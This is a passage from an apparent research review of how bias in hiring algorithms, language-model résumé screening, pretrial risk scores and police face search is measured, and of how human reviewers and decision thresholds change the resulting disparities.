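Even a real drop in the average score may not mean less bias. Suppose a model scores 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 on four items in English, and 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3 in translation. The average falls from 0.6 to the neutral score of 0.5, but the model's preference on each item is as strong as before. Kumar's results were similar. Scores in the other languages were generally about as far from 0.5 as in English, but the pattern across items differed. An item's English score had a correlation of 0.48 with its score after rewording and only 0.23 with its score after translation. Poor translation does not explain the difference, since the correlation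 was still only 0.27 for translations judged fully faithful. Nor does unreliability in the translated scores. In Hindi and Spanish, where Kumar also reworded the translated items, the correlations between scores before and after rewording were 0.84 and 0.82, although those rewordings stayed close to the original text.

Simple programming errors can distort measurements of bias as much as translation can. When Kumar deliberately misread the benchmarks' labels in ways that could easily happen by accident, the models appeared to lean against stereotypes in English, and every reliable difference between languages disappeared.

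### What an audit has to vary

The effect of realistic hiring prompts in the 2025 models is probably real, because it appeared in models from several developers, favoured the same groups, and mostly disappeared when Karvonen and Marks edited the representations of race and sex. Bias is probably also concentrated in ambiguous emergency calls. The apparent effect of rewording in Vohra and Ravikiran's study came from mismatched applications, and ties between identical applications result from audit design. It is not yet clear whether the latest models still respond to company descriptions, or whether the differences between English and Mandarin calls are larger than the noise from rewriting a call.

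An audit of a hiring model should therefore use the employer's full prompt, including its description of the company and the job, and have the model accept about as many applicants as the employer will. It should concentrate on borderline applicants, for whom a name can change the result, and test every language in which people will apply. If the model ranks lists, the auditor should rotate the order in which applicants appear. The auditor should also use the same applications for every group, vary a harmless detail for comparison, and plant a disparity to show what size of gap the audit could detect.

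Such an audit must be large. Suppose changing the name changes one interview decision in ten. With about 220 pairs of applications, roughly the number for each combination of model and instruction in Karvonen and Marks's study, chance can produce a gap of 4 percentage points in either direction. An audit would need about 2,000 pairs to detect a true gap of 2 points four times out of five, and more if many of the pairs share a résumé. A vendor that wanted to cover ten company descriptions, two levels of selectivity and two languages would need 80,000 pairs and would still have to guess what prompts its customers will write. An employer with one prompt and one language could test its own configuration with 2,000.

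## From a model's output to a decision about a person

Two steps lie between a model's score and what happens to an applicant. A rule turns the scores into decisions, usually because there are fewer places than applicants, and then a person may follow the result, adjust it or ignore it. Either step can create a disparity that was not visible in the scores, or reduce one that was. A vendor can simulate the first step before selling the product, but the second depends on the customer's staff, whose behavior varies widely between workplaces.

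### Many scores and few places

Audits of language models often compare the average scores of two groups. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) tests whether this comparison predicts who gets selected. It uses two tasks and ten open models with about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

In the first task, a model read a résumé for one of four jobs and answered whether the candidate was a good fit. The candidate's score was the probability the model assigned to "Yes". Each pool contained eight candidates, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups, and those with the highest scores were selected. In the second task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by students from ten Asian countries and territories. The researchers simulated the selection 1,800 times for résumés and 1,200 times for essays.

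They then calculated how strongly each measure of bias correlated with the gap in selection rates between a group and a reference group (White men for the résumés, native speakers for the essays). These are the correlations when there was one place to fill.

| Measure of bias in the scores | Résumé screening | Essay grading |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average scores | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | 0.86 |
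| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.79 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The second and third measures compare the whole distribution of scores in each group, not only the averages. In essay grading, any of the four measures would have been a reasonable guide to the selection gap, but in résumé screening only the rank-based measure was. The average score's correlation with the selection gap stayed low, between 0.13 and 0.19, even when five of the eight candidates were selected.

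The likely reason is how the scores were distributed. Essay scores were spread fairly evenly around the middle, while résumé scores were bunched near the top, with a few candidates far below. Those few candidates strongly affect a group's average but have no chance of a place, and tiny differences among the top candidates decide who gets in. Suppose four people from each of two groups compete for three places.

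| | Scores | Average | Places won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.20 | 0.78 | 3 |
| Group B | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.29 | 0.78 | 0 |

The averages are identical, so a vendor that compared them would report no bias. The *rank-biserial correlation* depends only on the order of the scores. Across all possible pairs of one person from each group, it is the share in which the person from A scores higher minus the share in which the person from B does. A's top three candidates each score higher than all four members of B, and A's weakest candidate scores lower than all four, so A is higher in 12 of the 16 pairs and B in 4. The result is 12/16 − 4/16, or 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that neither group tends to rank higher and 1 means that A always does.

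The common measures would also have misled a buyer comparing products. When Cyberey and colleagues ranked the ten models for résumé screening, these measures often placed models with larger selection gaps among the fairer ones.

The success of the rank-based measure is not very surprising, since selection also depends only on the order of the scores. But the measure can fail. If group A's four members come first, second, seventh and eighth, each group ranks higher in half of the between-group pairs, so the measure is 0, but if there are two places to fill, A takes both. A vendor that knows how many people its customer will select can predict the disparity better by simulating the selection, just as it needs to know the customer's cut-off to predict an impact ratio. This fits the tendency view, because the disparity in selection was predictable from the model's scores, provided that the tester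 knew what decision the scores would be used for.

It also makes it hard to tell from many of the audit results described earlier how many hiring decisions would change. An advantage of 0.16 points out of 10 for women, as in the Japanese résumés, might change almost no decisions or a great many, depending on how many candidates score near the cutoff.

### What a reviewer can do to a disparity

Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. A recruiter follows the tool's advice for 70% of the applicants in each group and selects half of the remaining 30% in each. She selects 57 people from A and 43 from B, so the gap between the groups' selection rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14.

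Now suppose the tool recommends 50 people from each group, but the recruiter interviews 90% of those recommended from group A and only 60% of those from group B. She interviews 45 people from A and 30 from B, so the impact ratio is 1.0 for the tool's recommendations but 0.67 for the interviews. The effect of human review therefore depends on whether people follow the advice equally often for each group, and on how they choose when they don't follow it.

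### Laypeople with a risk score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants, including their race, and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score from a model that Green and Chen had trained on court records to resemble the tools US courts use. The model was calibrated and did not use race.

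Because both groups of participants judged the same 500 defendants, the researchers could calculate how far the score moved people's estimates:

influence = (estimate with score − estimate without score) / (score − estimate without score)

If people estimate a 30% risk on their own, and people who see a score of 40% estimate 36%, the score's influence is 0.6, because 36% is six-tenths of the way from 30% to 40%. The average influence was 0.61. Scores lower than people's own estimates had the same influence for Black and White defendants, but higher scores had an influence of 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White defendants.

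The difference in estimated risk was small. Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White defendants, and whether this difference is statistically significant depends on the analysis. Participants' estimates also exceeded the score 30% of the time for Black defendants and 22% of the time for White defendants. Race did not explain these departures once Green and Chen accounted for the defendants' other characteristics. Participants were adding risk for past convictions and missed court dates, which were more common among the Black defendants and which the model had already counted.

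The score still made people more accurate, reducing their false positive rate from 17.7% to 14.8%, with similar relative improvements for both races. But the score alone had a rate of 10.1%, so adding human judgement increased the errors. Participants also could not tell when to trust the score. Their opinions of its accuracy and fairness were unrelated to how accurate or fair it had been on the cases they saw, which is a problem for anyone who relies on reviewers to notice a biased product.

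### Recruiting with biased advice

Green and Chen gave people advice from a calibrated tool, whereas Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave participants biased advice in *No Thoughts Just AI*. The 528 participants completed 1,526 scenarios. In each one, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The jobs ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships of student or heritage groups indicated their race.

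The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so they could control the bias. Some scenarios had no advice or even-handed advice. Others had moderately biased advice, with rates of bias taken from tests of real language models. For well-paid jobs, for example, this advice favoured White over Black candidates about 84% of the time. They also reversed the direction of the bias and tested severe versions in which the advice always favoured one group.

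Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. The trade publication HR Dive reports that participants' choices were as biased as the advice when its bias was moderate, and only slightly less biased when it was severe. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. That effect came from taking the test before choosing, and nobody knows how long it would last in an office.

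Wilson and colleagues had chosen résumés of similar quality, so participants rarely had a good reason to disagree with a recommendation. Real applicants differ more, and a recruiter might overrule a tool that recommended an obviously weaker one. But a name is most likely to affect a model's output when candidates are similar, which is also when people may be least able to correct the bias.

If reviewers copy a tool's output, the tool's disparity is a good forecast of the disparity in their decisions. This supports product-level assessments, but not human review as a safeguard.

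### Judges and the same advice in different places

Judges in Kentucky did not simply follow their risk assessment tool. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the tool scores defendants and classifies them as low, moderate or high risk, and that judges heard the category but not the exact score. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money for bail. The risk categories stayed the same, and the law made no new recommendation for high-risk defendants.

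Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of advice from the effect of a prediction. Across about 142,000 cases, she compared the change in bail decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk ones. The recommendation increased the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants.

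If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than White defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points, up from between one and two points before the law. Testing the tool alone could have revealed the 3.3-point gap, but not the other 6 points.

Most of the difference arose between judges. When Albright compared Black and White defendants who came before the same judge, the difference in the effect shrank by about three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation about 4 points less. The judges are elected, and Albright suggests that the recommendation gave them political cover if someone they released committed a crime, but less cover in racially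 mixed counties. She can't confirm this motive from her data, and the relationship with the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant once she accounts for whether a county is rural.

The law also required judges to consider the risk categories, so part of the measured effect could come from judges starting to use categories they had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already been consulting the categories in about 81% of cases. Correcting for the other cases reduces the effect of the recommendation near the high-risk threshold from 7.6 points to 6.2.

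In Virginia, judges' discretion reduced one disparity and increased another. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied a risk score that recommends alternatives to prison for some people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Defendants who scored just low enough for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it. But judges followed the recommendation in fewer than half the cases where it applied.

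Being young raises a defendant's risk score substantially. If judges had fully followed the score, the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It rose by only 4 points, because judges continued to treat youth as a reason for leniency. Whether they corrected an unfairness or introduced an error depends on whether a sentence should reflect blame or prevent crime, which no test of the score's accuracy can settle.

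Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparity, though they could not rule out a moderate one. Disparity did increase in the courts that responded most to the score. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards White defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

### Recruiters who can look beyond the list

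The most encouraging field evidence comes from Denmark's largest job portal, Jobindex. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) examined 58,765 vacancies for which the portal's recruiters contacted potential candidates between 2023 and 2025. For each vacancy, an algorithm suggested 100 people from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the suggestions before searching the database themselves, or skip them. The portal hid candidates' names, photographs and sex from recruiters.

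The table shows the rate at which women in the database were selected divided by the rate for men.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's top suggestions, with no human review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions first | 0.85 |
| Of these, candidates taken from the suggestions | 0.79 |
| Of these, candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

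The first row is hypothetical, because Jobindex never contacted people automatically. The other rows suggest that recruiters corrected part of the algorithm's imbalance when they chose from its list, and more of it when they did their own searches. Among recruiters who looked at the suggestions, the ratio also rose at each step, from 0.73 for the CVs that appeared on their screens to 0.78 for those they opened and 0.85 for the people they contacted.

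It's less certain that seeing the suggestions made the recruiters' own searches more balanced. Recruiters chose which vacancies to use the suggestions for, so those vacancies may differ from the rest. The algorithm's suggestions were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters looked at them (0.71) than for all vacancies (0.70), which hints at such a difference. The comparison is also with everyone in the database rather than the people qualified for each job, so an unbiased recruiter could still contact fewer women if more of the vacancies were in construction than in nursing.

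The overall ratio also hides large differences between occupations. When Kaya and Bogers compared the people contacted with the CVs in the same occupational category, the ratio was 0.37 for telecommunications and 2.43 for medical secretaries. These differences are far larger than the one between the algorithm and the recruiters. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers did not report whether human review had the same effect in each occupation.

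### When review helps

Recruiters at Jobindex could reject the suggestions and find other people. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues had to pick three of five similar candidates and had little information besides the advice. This may explain much of the difference between the results. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a shortlist cannot add someone the tool left off.

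Consistency between reviewers also seems to matter. In Kentucky, the disparity came mainly from judges in different places responding differently to the same advice. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the balance between men and women, perhaps because the recruiters all used the same search system and none could see a candidate's sex. An employer could copy those conditions, but hiding names does not hide everything that indicates a person's group.

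A balanced shortlist does not guarantee a balanced selection either. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier experiment in which people chose from lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced the gender gap in some professions but not in others, where the people choosing had strong preferences.

### From participants to professionals

Green and Chen warn that their participants were not judges. People paid a few dollars for an online task have no reputation to protect, no colleagues to consult and no experience of the cases that went wrong. Virginia's judges appeared to use the risk score less over the years, and a session of about 20 minutes cannot reproduce that change. An experiment on isolated individuals also cannot detect a disparity like Kentucky's, which arose because judges in different counties serve different populations.

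However, professional experience may not protect people against bad advice. In the résumé experiment, participants who had hired people before were influenced as much as those who had not. This finding was exploratory, though, and having hired someone is not the same as being a recruiter. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI tended to accept inconsistent recommendations. Experience may even make people less careful. In another experiment that Kaya and Bogers describe, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

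The experiments are therefore better evidence of the mistakes reviewers can make than of how often professionals make them. To find out whether its own staff correct a tool's disparities, an employer has to record the tool's recommendation and the final decision for every applicant. It then has to compare how often they overrule the tool in each group, which a vendor cannot do before the sale.

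## Records of hiring tools in use

Outsiders rarely see what a hiring tool recommended for real applicants. The largest such record is the pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues analysed. It covers 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions, in industries from finance to warehousing. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could have confidential information removed from the paper but could not veto the findings.

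### One product, hundreds of models

Pymetrics used 555 models for the 1,746 positions. It based each model on how a client's chosen employees had played the Pymetrics games. A bank that chose its best analysts and a warehouse that chose its best packers would get different models from the same games, and the two models might rate the same applicant differently.

Each model gave applicants a score between 0 and 1. Bommasani and colleagues counted applicants who scored above 0.5 as recommended and the rest as rejected. At the average position, 58.2% of applicants were recommended. Positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read all of them.

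### Pooled rates and rates by position

The table compares the pooled results with those for separate positions. It leaves out applicants with no recorded race and positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Rate ÷ White rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
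|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

In the pooled data, every group passes the four-fifths rule comfortably. But 82 individual positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. These figures include a correction for the number of tests, which should keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged positions. Without the correction, 136 positions would be flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants.

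If the hiring tools had recommended everyone who applied to the flagged positions at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. The Asian figure is larger because far more Asian people applied.

The flagged positions were a tenth of the total but received a quarter of Black applicants' applications, because they tended to attract more applicants. Positions with many applicants were more likely to be flagged partly because the same shortfall is easier to establish among thousands of applicants than among fifty. Some unflagged positions therefore had too few applicants to determine whether there was a shortfall.

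The results also varied by type of work. Adverse impact on Black applicants appeared in 3.1% of the sales positions tested, 7.3% of those in office support, 14.7% of those in management and 16.7% of those in computing and mathematics. Pooling positions by occupation still hid most of this adverse impact. Computing and mathematics narrowly passed, with a combined ratio of 0.81. Only architecture and engineering failed as a group, with a ratio of 0.65 for Black applicants across just eight positions and 0.79 for Asian applicants across ten.

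Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped applicants by both race and sex, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women. This figure is not quite comparable with the 25.9% for all Black applicants, because the rule compares each group with the highest selection rate, and dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise that rate.

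### How pooling hides a shortfall

Pooling can hide opposite disparities when they cancel out, as in the earlier example of two employers. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains the pymetrics result this way, using an imaginary tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs.

Only four positions had an adverse impact on White applicants, so cancelling can't be the main explanation. Dilution is more likely. Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 applicants from each group for each of nine positions, but for a tenth it recommends 60 of 100 from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. The tenth position has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 570/600, or 0.95.

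Pooling can even hide a shortfall that exists at every employer, if the groups apply to different places.

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous employer | 40 of 50 (80%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Strict employer | 60 of 150 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Pooled | 100 of 200 (50%) | 105 of 200 (52.5%) | 1.05 |

Group B does worse at each employer but better overall because most of its members applied to the more generous one. Something like this may have happened on a small scale at pymetrics, where the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.84 within positions and 0.90 in the pooled data. But some of that difference comes from comparing each group with whichever group did best at each position. Even White applicants average only 0.96 on that measure.

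US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, so pooling data across employers isn't the natural way to use it. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official example for New York City's audit rules appears to pool a vendor's data across employers.

### What the earlier audit could see

In a white paper for buyers, pymetrics (2023) stated that it removed bias from each of its algorithms in advance, and compared an AI audit to the safety tests a new car goes through before anyone drives it. Wilson and colleagues carried out a test of this kind on pymetrics in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics paid Northeastern University for the audit before seeing the findings, and Wilson, the lead auditor, published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report on his page *Algorithm Audits*.

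The auditors inspected the code behind seven pymetrics client models, but had the data for only one. They mainly wanted to know whether the code applied the four-fifths rule before a model's release. They tried to get a biased model past the checks by supplying manipulated data about a client's employees, and failed every time. The software allowed staff to upload an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed.

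By agreement, they did not check the results of models already in use. They also left out combinations of race and sex, and did not ask whether the games predict performance at work. They warned that the people in the bias test had applied for other clients' jobs and might not resemble a new client's applicants. They were reassured by the company's statement that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed.

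On their project page, Bommasani and colleagues attribute the clean results of earlier studies to pooling. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) gives the same explanation and adds that Harver now owns pymetrics. The explanation is correct for an analysis that pymetrics' own researchers published in 2023, but the 2021 audit didn't pool employers. It examined how individual models were tested on a balanced sample of past players, whereas the 2026 study used actual applicants. Distribution shift is therefore a better explanation than pooling for their different results.

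Nobody has published the pre-release test results for the models behind the 82 positions. If the models that failed in use had passed those tests, this would be strong evidence against the built-in view. Chance can also push a measured ratio below 0.8 when the true ratio is slightly above it, and the significance test doesn't rule this out because it checks only whether the two rates differ. For example, a model that would recommend 60% of group A and 49% of group B in the long run has a true ratio of 0.82, but with 500 applicants from each group, its measured ratio would fall below 0.8 more than a third of the time. Some of the 82 models may therefore have barely passed before release and barely failed afterwards.

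Bommasani and colleagues also don't report how many of these positions pymetrics had found through its own retesting, or how long it took to replace the models. The retesting may have worked as described and still come too late for the first few thousand applicants.

### What the pymetrics records leave open

The missing data on race are the most obvious weakness. Bommasani and colleagues expect they underestimated the total harm, because they could not count affected applicants who withheld their race and could not test positions where few people reported it. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the percentages are less certain, since people who state their race may score differently from those who don't.

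The applicants were also spread around the world. Only 16% are recorded as living in the United States, more than half have no recorded country, and the most common city is London. The study applies US racial categories and a US threshold to every applicant. If a position drew Asian applicants mainly from one country and White applicants mainly from another, a difference between countries would look like a difference between races.

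The records contain recommendations, not hires, so they don't show whether recruiters enlarged or reduced the disparities. They also don't include job performance, so nobody can use them to check equalised odds or calibration. An employer might be able to defend an adverse impact by proving that the test picked better workers, but Bommasani and colleagues couldn't check whether it did.

Positions differed in several ways at once, which is the main difficulty in using the study to tell whether fairness belongs to a model or to its context. A position with adverse impact might have had an unusual model, an unusual set of applicants, or both. The study therefore compares contexts within one product and does not follow one fixed model across contexts. The data could support a more direct test, since the average model served about three positions, but the paper does not report how the same model's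 impact ratio varied among them.

Another way to separate the causes would be to run every model on the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics do this with a random sample, which gave results for 939 applicants on 495 models, but they used the results to study repeated rejection. Black applicants make up 3.6% of the full dataset, so the sample probably contains only about 34, too few to compare the models by race.

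The technology is also old. Pymetrics applied support vector machines, a standard method from the 1990s, to features of how people played games. Language models that read résumés may vary more between employers than these older tools did, because each employer can change the prompt, or they may vary less, because many employers use the same underlying model.

### People rejected everywhere

An employer with good records can discover adverse impact in its own positions, but not what happened to its rejected applicants at other companies. About 534,000 people in the pymetrics data applied to more than one position, which allowed Bommasani and colleagues to follow them across positions.

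Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, and the decisions had been independent, the figure would have been 0.418⁴, or about 3%. The study used a more exact baseline, calculated from the rejection rates of the positions people actually applied to, and the real rate of total rejection exceeded it for every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, or about 21 people, were rejected by all ten.

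Few of these people were scored by the same model twice. More than one company used each of 42 models, so 142 pairs of employers had a model in common, but hardly anyone applied to both employers in a pair. The more common cause was probably that different models gave similar weight to the same stored game results.

The models may simply have agreed about weak applicants, as human recruiters might. To test this, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The invented applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would have been if each decision were independent. Among those with three applications, for example, 41.6% got no positive response, compared with an expected 43.8%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of such rejections at pymetrics may be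 distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters deliberately made their résumés about equally appealing, which gave the companies little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so recruiters working separately would probably turn down some of the same people. Without a measure of ability, the pymetrics data cannot show how much of the agreement was justified. The agreement still matters to someone who would do a job well but plays the games badly, because applying elsewhere gives them less of a second chance than it appears to.

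In the simulation with 939 applicants, even the least successful person received recommendations from 52 of the 495 models, which suggests that almost nobody would be rejected by all of them. But people don't apply everywhere. When the researchers limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually faced, people needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

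### When rival language models agree

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for similar agreement among ten open language models from ten developers, where it might be less expected than among models from one vendor. They gave each model a vacancy and two invented candidates from the same occupation, and asked which one to call for an interview. By changing one candidate's name and graduation year, they made eight versions that varied race (Black or White), sex and age (under 35 or over 45). They used 760 pairs of candidates, and each model compared the candidates in every version 20 times.

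The researchers counted a candidate as *systemically excluded* if at least nine of the ten models chose them in fewer than half the trials. They tested each model before and after *post-training*, the further training that turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates excluded by at least nine models | 5.6% | 17.3% |
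| Lowest rate among the eight demographic groups | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Highest rate among the eight demographic groups | 8.3% | 21.7% |

If the ten models had decided at random, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. Most of the increase in exclusions after post-training came from greater agreement among the models about qualifications. The match between candidate and vacancy accounted for 16.5% of the variation in decisions after post-training, up from 9.3%. Post-training may therefore have made each model better at selecting candidates, even though the ten together left more people without an interview.

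The differences between groups are harder to excuse, and mostly concern age. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Post-training moved eight of the ten models against older candidates, and all ten ended up favouring younger ones, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. The models also tended to favour Black candidates and women, but the average effect of post-training on these preferences depended heavily on a few models.

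An exclusion rate of 17.3% does not mean that 17.3% of workers would be shut out of the labour market. All ten models judged each candidate for the same vacancy, against the same rival, with the same instructions. A real job seeker faces different rivals at each employer, so someone who loses to a strong candidate at one may be the strongest at the next. The profiles were also short and artificial, and no employer was using the models to hire.

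The shared direction of the age bias is more informative because it suggests that part of the bias comes from the models themselves, as the built-in and tendency views hold, although the size of the bias varied about tenfold. An employer that audited only its own model might detect a preference for younger candidates, but it would not learn that the older applicants it rejected would probably face the same preference at other companies, or that switching to a competitor's model might not help.

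### A public employment service in Barcelona

The pymetrics data contain little about the staff who used the recommendations. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines more of the process at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which uses a commercial search platform called TalentClue to help put job seekers forward for vacancies. Its data cover about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between September 2017 and September 2022.

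The process had seven stages. An employer submitted a vacancy, and the agency assigned it to an analyst. The analyst chose search terms and filters, and the platform ran the search and returned a set of profiles. The analyst then drew up a shortlist by hand, and the employer interviewed people and decided whom to hire.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists for different kinds of vacancy were less even.

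| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, higher than their rate in any salary band, so the salary figures must leave out many vacancies. Even within the same sector, the women's profiles usually went to worse-paid vacancies than the men's (in 15 of 20 sectors). The average pay difference across all vacancies was €1,147 a year.

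The gap between the sexes was widest at ages 46 to 55, where analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. The data contain nobody above that age band, although people aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The auditors could not establish whether the service excluded older people or failed to reach them, or whether someone removed them from the data.

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall results would have found this system fair. That is true of an audit of hiring alone. But across all vacancies, analysts shortlisted women less often than men, by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 in 2022, so a pooled check of the shortlists would have revealed a problem, at least in the early years. The parity in hiring is also less certain than it appears, because the agency does not systematically collect data on what happens after it sends a shortlist to an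 employer.

Over the same period, the share of candidates shortlisted fell from about 18% to about 9%. That alone would shrink a gap measured in percentage points, but it doesn't explain all of the change. If those figures are roughly the averages for men and women, the women's rate rose from about 0.7 of the men's to nearly 0.9. Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining or any other deliberate attempt to reduce the gap. An audit from either 2017 or 2022 would therefore have been inaccurate for the other year.

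Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas.ai, which sells audits, and she used its method. She recommends that organisations monitor their systems continuously with support from outside evaluators, which would create business for firms like Eticas.ai. She also divided the data in many ways, so some ratios would fall below 0.8 by chance alone. The differences by salary and contract are probably not due to chance, because they are large and based on many cases. But the data don't include qualifications or experience, and differences in these could explain some of the results.

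The audit can't show whether the disparities came from the platform or the analysts. TalentClue did not disclose its rules for matching and ranking candidates, or the results of any fairness tests, to Barcelona Activa or the auditor. Its filters let analysts search by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of whether they did, what search terms they used, which profiles the search left out, or why they rejected profiles it returned. The agency could have filled some of these gaps by saving each search and its results, but it would have needed the vendor's cooperation to find out why the platform ranked one profile above another.

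## Police, welfare and medical systems under changed settings and populations

Hiring records rarely show why a tool disadvantaged a group in one place but not in another, because the model, the applicants and the staff usually all differ between the two. Some police, welfare and medical systems allow closer comparisons, which together help separate the effects of changing a tool's threshold, population and purpose.

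### One face search at five thresholds

When UK police have a picture of someone they can't identify, for example from a CCTV or doorbell camera, they can compare it with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on this system, which is part of the Police National Database, reports around 25,000 searches a month. Software from Cognitec scores how closely each custody photograph resembles the picture and returns those that score above a threshold. A trained operator and then an investigating officer examine the results.

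*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets to search a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, which had equal numbers of women and men from three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. In the other 3,914 it did not, so any photograph the software returned was a false positive.

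| Threshold | True match found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

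The software, faces and database are the same in every row, so the threshold alone accounts for the changes. A vendor that tested only at 0.90 could report that there were no false positives. At 0.80, the disparities are large and statistically significant, and among Black people they affect almost only women.

Newspapers reported that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women, which was true at a threshold of 0.80 (9.9% against 0.1%). That ratio is very imprecise, because the rate for all White people, 0.04%, equals its own standard error, as it would if there had been a single false match. The gap in percentage points is much more reliable. As the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the gap between Black and White people grows from about 5 points to 39, while the ratio shrinks to about 4.

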